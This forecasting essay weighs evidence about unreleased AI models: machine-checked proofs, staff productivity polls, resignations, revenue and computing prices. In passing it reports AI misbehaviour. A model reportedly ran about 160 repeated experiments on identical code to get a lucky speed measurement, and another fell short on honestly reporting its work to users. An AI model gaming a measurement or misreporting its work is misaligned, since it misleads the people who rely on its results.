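People without access to an unreleased model can check some of its results instead of taking the company's word for them. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. If a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can verify every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually much easier than checking a long argument.

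Even when a model's proof is correct, someone who knows the literature has to check that it is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found solutions in published papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. The proofs may have been correct, so checking them in Lean would not have exposed the mistake.

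OpenAI's later results are much more significant. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom helped verify the paper. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, each with a Lean certificate. They included new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and a long-sought example in group theory. Bloom called them "big news" and ranked them above the May result.

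OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that its next internal model, whose training began on 28 August, had already resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems. On 6 October the company published 722 papers, which included an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof of the hypothesis itself, made with AI, followed in November.

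Two more releases came late that month. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes OpenAI's AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation. One of the solutions was checked in Lean. An internal Claude model produced Anthropic's four papers on lattice cryptography, which also have machine-checked proofs. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the current American standards. That limits its practical importance, but the mathematics may still be just as hard.

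### What does the proof leave out?

A proof does not show how many attempts the model needed to find it. When OpenAI published the August results, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve, and asked to see the prompts.

OpenAI filled part of this gap in October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the 722 papers fall into 372 groups. The success rate was therefore about 9% if each group counts as one solved problem, and at most 18% if each paper does.

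How strongly a result suggests a better model can depend on the number of problems attempted. Suppose a model no better than the public ones had a one-in-10,000 chance of solving any given open problem. If it tried 4,000 problems, it would have a 33% chance of solving at least one, so a single announced solution would be modest evidence of a better model. But it would solve only 0.4 problems on average, so luck could not explain 372 solutions.

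Cost is easy to misread too. OpenAI wrote in August that the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" would cost about $2,000. That sounds like the total for all ten problems, but Willison took it as the price of each, which would make the total ten times higher. Either way, it covers only the successes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average October result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the total was about 32 hours of thinking for each of the 372 groups. That much computing is still very cheap for research mathematics, and costs far less than the millions of dollars that OpenAI spent on computing for Navier–Stokes.

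People prepared the August manuscripts with the model, but OpenAI attributed the mathematical arguments to the model alone. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, so hidden coaching is unlikely to explain most of them. People still chose the problems, and choosing good problems is a large part of research.

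It is hardest to judge whether the skill transfers to other work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the May result came from a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics, so companies are not simply building better theorem provers. But a model that fails nine times out of ten is very useful in mathematics because a checker can reject the failures, and most offices have no such checker. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short partly on reporting its work honestly to users, a fault that matters much less when Lean checks the output.

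A company could close most of these gaps without giving away the model:

| Left open by the proof | What the company should publish | Given in August | Given in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A list of problems fixed in advance, with every failure | Not given | About 4,000 problems tried |
| Cost | Computing used on failures as well as successes | About $2,000 for the solutions | Average for each result |
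| Human help | Prompts, hints and edits | Help with manuscripts | Mostly one prompt to one agent |
| Reliability | Success rates over repeated runs, and how often the model offers a false proof | Not given | Overall share solved |
| Transfer | The same model's results on work that no computer can check | Not given | Not given |
| Timing | When training began and ended | Not given | Start of training |

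The fixed list matters most, because it prevents a company from choosing the problems after it knows which ones its model can solve.

Mathematicians have asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The request appears in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which the independent advisory group AGMAI wrote after more than 600 people answered its survey. The paper's first priority is human understanding of AI-generated results. OpenAI followed much of the group's advice on publication but refused to stop the testing. If companies did agree to stop, mathematicians might be better off, but forecasters would lose one of their few checkable sources of evidence about unreleased models.

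### How far should these results move a forecast?

Proofs from unreleased models mainly affect the estimated level of capability. Each proof sets a minimum for what a company's best model could do in mathematics by a certain date, and it can appear before any benchmark score. Astra's ten results appeared about a month before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems. Forecasters who had raised their estimates in August were right.

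At the launch, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported results in geometry, coding theory and group theory that appear to be the August results again. The 98% score was new, but it saturated the benchmark. The October papers are therefore valuable evidence that the next internal model was stronger still. They justify a large increase in a forecaster's estimate of mathematical ability and a much smaller increase for general ability.

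Forecasters should update less on Anthropic's lattice papers, because there are only four, all in one narrow field, and they came after OpenAI had shown that an unreleased model could do original mathematics in bulk. The papers do make it less likely that OpenAI has a technique its rivals lack.

The results are much weaker evidence about the rate of progress. The ten results published in August were selected from an unknown number of attempts, so comparing them with the 372 groups in October doesn't establish a 37-fold improvement. To measure the rate, OpenAI would have to give both models the same problems and the same computing budget. The 24 days between the start of training and the September announcement are also a poor measure, because the "new" model may have been built on months of earlier work. OpenAI restarted its large paused run on the same day that the model's training began.

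The date of a milestone depends on whether the forecast is about what a company has or what the public can use. With a typical lag of three months before release, a milestone expected in public models in June 2028 should arrive inside a company in March. News of a strong internal model should make those dates earlier only if the model was ahead of the trend when it was completed. The October model may well have been ahead in mathematics. For a milestone such as automating office work, the less of the job a computer could check, the less the proofs should move the date.

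## What do staff reports and insiders' statements show?

The staff of AI companies can judge work that the proof assistant Lean cannot check, such as a research plan or a decision about which experiment to drop. They also often use new models weeks before anyone outside does. Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, relied heavily on their judgement because the model had saturated the company's automated research tests.

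Anthropic asked its staff two questions that are easy to confuse. It asked how much more productive AI had made them, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. It also asked whether Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher, but only 18 people got that question.

### How much faster did the staff feel?

Nine days after the launch, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) explained that the 4x came from an informal Slack poll, which 130 people chose to answer. Anthropic asked only for a quick estimate of how much more they had produced in the past week than they would have without AI, counting only core projects that their team would have done anyway. The options were 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, and 20x and above.

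A geometric mean multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root, which reduces the influence of a few very high answers. For example, answers of 1.5, 3, 5 and 10 have a geometric mean of 3.9 and an ordinary average of 4.9. Respondents could not answer "4x", so the result may hide a lot of disagreement. Anthropic describes the spread as wide.

The volunteers may also have been the most enthusiastic AI users. If, for example, they represent half the technical staff and the other half gets only 1.5x from AI, the geometric mean for all technical staff would be the square root of 4 × 1.5, or about 2.4x.

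Anthropic considers the poll reasonably useful for tracking changes over time but is very unsure about the figure itself. Respondents take on different work as models improve, so they have to compare their actual week with a hypothetical one.

### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Of the 18 people in the smaller survey, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four others thought there was at least a 50% chance it could do so after three months of work on scaffolding, the software and tools around a model. About 13 thought it could already manage a day-long task on its own.

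The staff made specific complaints about Mythos Preview, saying that it struggled with ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work and understanding the organisation's priorities. In one case, it was supposed to make some code faster but ended up running about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic had no commercial reason to publicise such failures, though the failures supported its conclusion that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

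The survey, often taken as a sign of rapid progress, used a different procedure from the earlier survey on Claude Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, contrasts those five people with the earlier survey's result, which was that nobody thought the model could replace a junior researcher even with three months of extra work. But five of its 16 respondents had at first given the model at least an even chance, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then contacted these respondents and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, although one never directly answered the question again.

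Anthropic held no such conversations about Mythos Preview, so the fair comparison is between the initial answers, which were five out of 16 for Opus 4.6 and five out of 18 for Mythos Preview. On this question, the surveys show no progress between the two models.

METR had other objections to the Opus 4.6 survey. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. The lowest answer option covered every probability from zero to 50%. Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, which could have pushed the result down.

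The replacement survey may therefore understate what models can do, while the productivity poll probably overstates it. Their results are compatible in any case, because an assistant can save an expert a lot of time without being able to do the expert's job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, calls full replacement an extremely high bar.

### What does "uplift" mean?

People measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work, in several ways. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, distinguishes four of them in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply to Anthropic's figure.

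| Meaning | Question | What 4x would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it? | Four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many similar staff would the company need without AI? | A company four times the size |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | Four weeks instead of one |
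| Share of work done by AI | How much of the work did AI do? | No clear equivalent |

A company would gain much more from making everyone four times as fast than from hiring four times as many people, because many research steps have to wait for earlier ones. Measuring how much AI speeds up people's current tasks can exaggerate the benefit, since some of those are minor tasks they would have skipped without AI. Anthropic tried to exclude such tasks from its poll, but it still asked people about their own output rather than the company's.

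The share of work done by AI is the least reliable guide. AI can write 90% of a program's lines while the programmer spends most of the day deciding what to build and checking the results. To do a whole job four times as fast, a person has to cut the time it takes by 75%. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development. If AI did all of that instantly and helped with nothing else, developers would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's staff also use models to debug code and run experiments, so their maximum speedup is higher, but 4x would require saving time on nearly everything they do.

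### What if the 4x were true?

Greenblatt's own estimate of the serial labour acceleration from Mythos Preview was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, though he had little confidence in its precision. He also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would put the acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

If Greenblatt came to believe in a true 4x, his median wait for an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI that a leading company would find so useful that it would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Greenblatt's forecast would shorten mainly because a true 4x would mean that today's models are closer to this milestone than he had thought.

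The poll alone should not change a forecast that much. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the 4x gain is real. If it is real, they expect a poll result this high 80% of the time. Because keen users volunteer and people overestimate their gains, they expect the same result 40% of the time even if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the probability rises only to about 10%.

### From faster staff to faster progress

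Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and AI models improve partly because companies train them with more of it. Greenblatt captures both facts in a simple model:

research speed = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment computing)^0.45

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

The second line assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs, which faster staff do not accelerate. If computing power for experiments stays the same, an uplift of 4x multiplies research speed by 4^0.55, or 2.14. Overall progress is then faster by a factor of 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.75. An uplift of 1.55x multiplies research speed by 1.27 and overall progress by about 1.2.

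Greenblatt is unsure about the exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible:

| Labour uplift | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| 4x | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |

The choice of exponent hardly matters for a small uplift, but at 4x it determines whether progress doubles, which is roughly Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. With an exponent of 0.55, a doubling would require an uplift of 5.3x.

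Anthropic's estimate was very different. Its system card estimates that a 4x uplift speeds up overall progress by less than 2x, and that doubling the pace would require an uplift about ten times larger. Greenblatt found this hard to believe because, under his formula, a 40x uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. For a 40x uplift to only double the pace, the exponent in his formula would have to be about 0.25.

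But with that exponent, the 4x uplift in Anthropic's poll speeds up overall progress by only about 1.3x, close to Greenblatt's 1.2x. The two sides differ greatly on how much faster the staff work and on how much that speeds up overall progress, but these differences largely cancel out. A forecaster who combined Anthropic's uplift with Greenblatt's exponent would estimate a faster pace than either side does.

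In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similarly modest figure on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, saying that coding models were providing a "total factor" speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%. That month, Anthropic staff reported that Opus 4.6 had made them 2.5 times as productive on average. If Amodei was describing overall progress, Greenblatt's formula would imply a labour uplift of about 1.45x to 1.6x, far below what staff reported.

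These figures don't explain why Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. Earlier models helped build it, but Anthropic's staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research. Todd also concludes that the uplift from Opus 4.6 was too small to have caused the jump. The poll is evidence about how quickly Anthropic could build the next model.

Anthropic also checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had devised. Because the company checked only positive claims, it could not have found contributions that staff had overlooked. Still, forecasters should be wary of what staff say in a model's first weeks.

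### Felt speed and measured speed

METR tested developers' impressions in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and, for each task from their own projects, randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but Dubach reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

The developers took 19% longer, so they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, but they thought they were working at 1.2 times. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting Anthropic's 4x for the same error would give 2.8x. For Greenblatt's 1.55x to be right, Anthropic's staff would have to be overestimating by a factor of 2.6. The trial is a good reason to distrust the 4x, but it doesn't establish the 1.55x, particularly as it tested much older tools on different people.

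A later experiment found some speed-up. In February, METR (2026) reported on a study, begun in August 2025, of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task times by 18% for the ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. These are uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, although both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR considers these estimates too low because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours without AI and two with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

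A small amount of selection in which tasks developers submit to an experiment can hide a large gain from AI. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI makes 70 of those hours 1.1 times as fast and the other 30 ten times as fast. All the work then takes about 67 hours, an uplift of 1.5x. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI makes 1.1 times as fast, the measured uplift is 1.1x.

Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown. Forecasters should treat 1.04x as close to a minimum for open-source developers in late 2025, not as an estimate for Anthropic in April 2026.

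Reported gains also depend on what people are asked to estimate. In a May survey by METR (2026), AI users gave a median estimate of 3x for the change in their speed, but only 1.4x to 2x for the change in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, and METR thinks this may be because they had the earlier research in mind.

### How soon would uplift reach an Automated Coder?

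The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolates uplift with a three-parameter model, which it combines with other methods in its full forecast. The model subtracts one from the uplift, because 1x means that AI adds nothing, and assumes that the remaining gain doubles at a steady rate:

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that coding uplift is now 2x, that the gain over 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If uplift were already 4x, the gain would have to grow only from 3 to 19, which would take about 13 months.

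| Coding uplift now | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 18 months | 26 months | 36 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

Accepting Anthropic's 4x instead of Kokotajlo's 2x brings the milestone forward by eight months. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to seven delays it by about as much, so a forecaster should put at least as much effort into estimating the doubling time as into choosing between the 4x and 2x figures.

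The milestone is less certain than the single figure of 20x suggests. The group's full model gives a median of 32x, which would add almost four months to the 21 months. Kokotajlo chose a lower figure because the full model doesn't account for the possibility that AI could do all coding tasks, but less efficiently than people. The simple model also assumes that the last tasks to be automated won't slow the trend.

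### When is a biased survey still useful?

A survey that exaggerates gains by the same factor each time can still show the right rate of growth. According to the AI Futures Project, the multiplier reported in staff surveys at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The reported gain over 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, which implies a doubling time of about two months. If staff had overstated the gain threefold both times, the true gain would have risen from about 0.08 to 1, which is also a factor of 12.

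This works only if the exaggeration stays the same. Suppose the staff were right about the 1.25x but were so enthusiastic by April that they reported 4x when the truth was Greenblatt's 1.55x. The true gain would have grown by a factor of only 2.2, with a doubling time of about six months. The reported figures would be the same as if the exaggeration had stayed constant.

The type of exaggeration also matters. If staff overstated their total speed by 20% both times, the true uplift would have gone from 1.04x to 3.3x. The gain above 1x would have grown by a factor of 56, so the surveys would have understated its growth.

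Changes in the survey can also create or hide a trend. The 2.5x figure for Opus 4.6 was an ordinary mean, while the 4x figure for Mythos Preview was a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers. The change of method would therefore have hidden part of any real increase, but the change in respondents could have pushed the result either way. Asking the same people about both models at the same time would be better. Anthropic ran a Slack poll to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 but published a figure only for Mythos Preview.

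There are two other estimates of the rate. Amodei said in February that the overall speed-up had been about 5% six months earlier, which implies a doubling time of between three and four months. Respondents to METR's May survey put the value of AI to their work at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. They expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which would be a sharp slowdown.

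The AI Futures Project noticed that Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and that a survey taken just after an unusual jump exaggerates the normal rate. Correcting for this lengthened the two-month estimate to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he respected the views of two other forecasters who thought growth was slower. His figure is partly a personal judgement, but it is well within the range of the other estimates.

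### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

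By contrast, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. The lab may have changed in the weeks between them, when it released new models. AI can also contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before, if the remaining problems are getting harder and people working alone would have slowed down.

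A modest speed-up would be hard to detect. Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year, so progress 1.2 times as fast would add less than three extra points in a year. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was more than six points wide. Google's internal index may be more precise, but a report of "no significant speed-up" is still much better evidence against a doubling than against a 1.2x speed-up.

The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it describes a measured trend and gives figures that later reports can update. "A major factor" could mean a tenth of recent progress or half of it. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining his company's success to the public, and a lab chief has reasons to make the lab's research methods sound advanced. The interview still raises the chance that the next measurement will show some acceleration, since few people are better placed to know what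 his staff are doing.

### What do resignations and open letters reveal?

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left that company too. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI's culture "broken".

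Resigning usually costs someone a salary and perhaps valuable shares, so it is good evidence of sincerity. But these two people's concerns were about risk and how the companies behave. Someone can resign over the likely effects of models that don't exist yet, or over a safety team's lack of influence, without having seen an unusually strong model.

A person's estimate of future AI risk can differ widely from their assessment of current models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% while judging current models low-risk. A forecaster who took the 10% as a hint about a secret model would be ignoring his judgment of current models.

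Resignations also happen in ordinary years. If 10,000 people do relevant work at the leading companies, and one in 2,000 leaves with a public warning each year for reasons unrelated to any new model, there would be five such departures a year. One departure can also encourage others, creating a cluster. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which gave staff another reason to leave unrelated to any new model.

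People sacrifice less by signing an open letter. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their signatures suggest that many insiders considered such automation close enough to prepare for. That is some evidence about when it might arrive, but someone could sign whether they expected it in one year or five. The signatures also aren't 1,100 independent observations, because colleagues use the same models and influence one another.

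A departing employee's statement would be much more useful to a forecaster if it described something specific, such as a task an internal model had completed and how often the model failed at it. Confidentiality agreements may prevent that. Departures can also distort later staff surveys. If the staff most sceptical of AI leave, the average reported uplift will rise even if the models and everyone else's work stay the same.

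## What do revenue, spending and computing prices show?

Unlike a company's own employees, customers pay to use its models, and they can stop if a model turns out to be useless. Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A company can train a model to do well on a test, but it would struggle to keep thousands of businesses spending money on something that doesn't help them. Todd also thinks competition from open models pushes prices below what AI is worth to its users, so revenue is more likely to understate usefulness than to exaggerate it.

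### How fast has revenue grown?

Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports similar growth of 3.1x, 4.7x and 7.5x for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, with their annualised revenue reaching $105 billion by August.

Annualised rates can make a short burst look like a lasting trend. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised growth in the first three months of 2026 at 81x. Its revenue tripled in that quarter, and would grow 81x over the year if it also tripled in each of the next three quarters.

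*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's filing for its stock market listing, which shows revenue growing by about 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and by about 47% in the third, to $17 billion. On an annual basis, growth fell from about 35x to 4.7x, so forecasters who extrapolated from the second quarter would have overestimated revenue in the third. They could also have underestimated growth by extrapolating from an apparent slowdown. In February, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth might be slowing, from 10x a year to 7x since July 2025, but by the end of March its revenue had tripled.

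### What would a doubling of revenue mean?

The AI Futures Project has fitted the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the ECI. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. A forecaster can turn this around to estimate a gain in capability from a rise in revenue:

gain in index points = 15 × log₁₀(new revenue / old revenue)

A doubling of revenue implies a gain of 15 × 0.301, or about 4.5 points. At the current 14 points a year, that is nearly four months of progress. Anthropic's filing gives these results:

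| Period | Revenue growth | Gain implied by the fit | Gain on the ECI trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.44x | 5.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.47x | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Year to the third quarter | 12x | 16 points | 14 points |

Taken literally, the quarterly figures mean that AI progress ran at 1.7 times its usual pace in the spring and 0.7 times in the summer, but Epoch's index rose at a steady rate through both. The fit does better over a whole year, though this is a weak test because it was fitted to similar historical data.

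The fit predicts revenue from capability, so using it to infer capability from revenue attributes all additional revenue to greater capability. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the fit leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers, and that the true relationship may not be exponential.

The result also depends on whose revenue the forecaster uses. If the index rises 14 points a year, each doubling of revenue corresponds to 4.2 points at Anthropic's long-run growth of 10x a year, 6.3 points at Anthropic and OpenAI's combined growth of 4.7x in 2025, and 7.9 points at OpenAI's 3.4x.

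### What else moves revenue?

When a customer moves a $1 million contract from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue rises but the industry's total revenue stays the same. The switch suggests that Anthropic's model suits that customer better, but the model may still not be ahead of the capability trend.

Adding the two companies' revenue together cancels out such switches, but the combined growth rate can still rise when neither company speeds up. Figures from You and Bye imply that in 2025 OpenAI grew from about $5.5 billion to $21 billion and Anthropic from $1 billion to $9 billion. If both had kept growing at those rates in 2026, their combined growth would have risen from 4.6x to 5.4x, only because the faster-growing company had become a larger part of the total. Combined growth was actually 7.5x, so some of the acceleration was real, and all of that came from Anthropic. Anthropic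 also counts the full price of sales through cloud providers, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

Computing power limits how much a company can sell. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing grows about 4x a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Revenue grew 12x in the year to that quarter, so revenue per dollar of computing roughly tripled if spending kept to its trend. A company can do that for a while by raising prices, running its models more efficiently or moving chips from research. After that, revenue can grow only about as fast as computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May finding that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth may therefore reflect a shortage of chips more than any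 weakness in its models.

Price cuts explain less of it. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%.

Slow adoption can keep revenue from tracking capability for years. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, as more people found uses for the existing ones. Revenue growth has also slowed while capability growth sped up. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached an annualised $1 billion in 2023, after launching ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its growth then slowed to 3x in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and the ECI began to rise faster.

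Revenue also comes from every model on sale, including old ones, and a model that isn't on sale earns almost nothing. Second-quarter growth compares average sales in April to June with those in January to March. The public could not buy a version of Mythos until June, so most of the 144% growth must have come from Anthropic's older models and coding tools. Growth then slowed in the third quarter, the first full one with a Mythos-class model on general sale.

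A forecaster should give one company's quarterly revenue a likelihood ratio close to 1. As a hypothetical example, revenue might more than double in 30% of quarters after a company builds a model far ahead of trend, and in 20% of other quarters. Seeing revenue more than double would then raise a 10% probability that the company had such a model to only 14%.

### What do spending commitments show?

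Companies have to order data centres long before they can sell the services that run in them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic has since committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

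A long-term commitment to buy computing is a costly signal in Spence's sense, because the company must pay even if its models disappoint and customers stay away. A restricted release mostly isn't such a signal. But the commitment only shows what managers expect to sell over many years, and they may be extrapolating the same trends as everyone else. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to sign long contracts, since it pays significantly more for computing on short ones.

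Spending is a poor guide to which company is ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* concludes that Anthropic almost certainly had far less computing power than OpenAI in 2025. Yet in April 2026, Anthropic's model was better than OpenAI's at developing exploits.

Spending on research computing is more useful, because it affects the rate of progress. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and that these purchases explain some of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's formula, four times as much computing for experiments makes research 1.9 times as fast even if AI gives the staff no extra help. The split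 is uncertain because Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives. Still, forecasters shouldn't assume that faster research at a company with a fast-growing budget is all due to AI.

Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. The researchers don't pay those prices, so this figure is easier to inflate than revenue. It would rise just as quickly if they left more agents running on tasks of little value.

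### Why did computing prices rise?

People should be willing to pay more for chips if the AI running on them does more valuable work. Todd estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. Each AI worker therefore costs about 20 cents an hour, compared with about $50 for an American office worker. If AI could do the office worker's job, chip prices would have a lot of room to rise.

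Rental prices normally fall by about 30% a year as more efficient chips arrive, but Todd reported that they had risen 30% in four months. On the usual trend they would have fallen by 11% in that time, so they were 46% higher than expected.

A rise in computing prices is even harder to convert into a gain in capability than a rise in revenue, because the price depends on how buyers respond. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed. If buyers cut their use by about 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, demand at the original price has to grow by only 14% to push prices up 30%. If they cut it by 2%, demand has to grow by 69%. Demand can also grow because more people use the same models.

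SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and describes several causes:

- Demand for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, soared. This is evidence of capability, but of models that were already public.
- Open models and image and video generators also became popular, and they show little about the frontier.
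- AI companies that had just raised money went looking for chips, which reflects investors' hopes as much as any model's performance.
- Memory chips cost four to five times as much as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices even further, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. That reduced supply and had nothing to do with how good the newest models were.

SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, so it has some incentive to encourage excitement about the market. But its index is based on surveys of more than 100 participants and covers contracts, which make up most of the business. Advertised prices often change only after contract prices do.

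Advertised prices also depend on which chips are on offer. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median hourly price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Sarı calculates each median from whatever providers list that month, so the larger increase may be partly due to expensive chips joining the list.

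Tunguz reports that the price of Nvidia's newer B200 chip more than doubled in six weeks in spring 2026, and that price jumps came with or after every major model release since September 2025. This timing is weak evidence of a link between capability and price, because frontier releases came eight days apart on average in 2026, by Segreto's count, so almost any jump would have come soon after one.

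High computing prices also make training and experiments more expensive. A forecaster who sees them can therefore raise their estimate of how useful today's models are and lower the rate of progress they expect.

### Is training compute a good proxy for capability?

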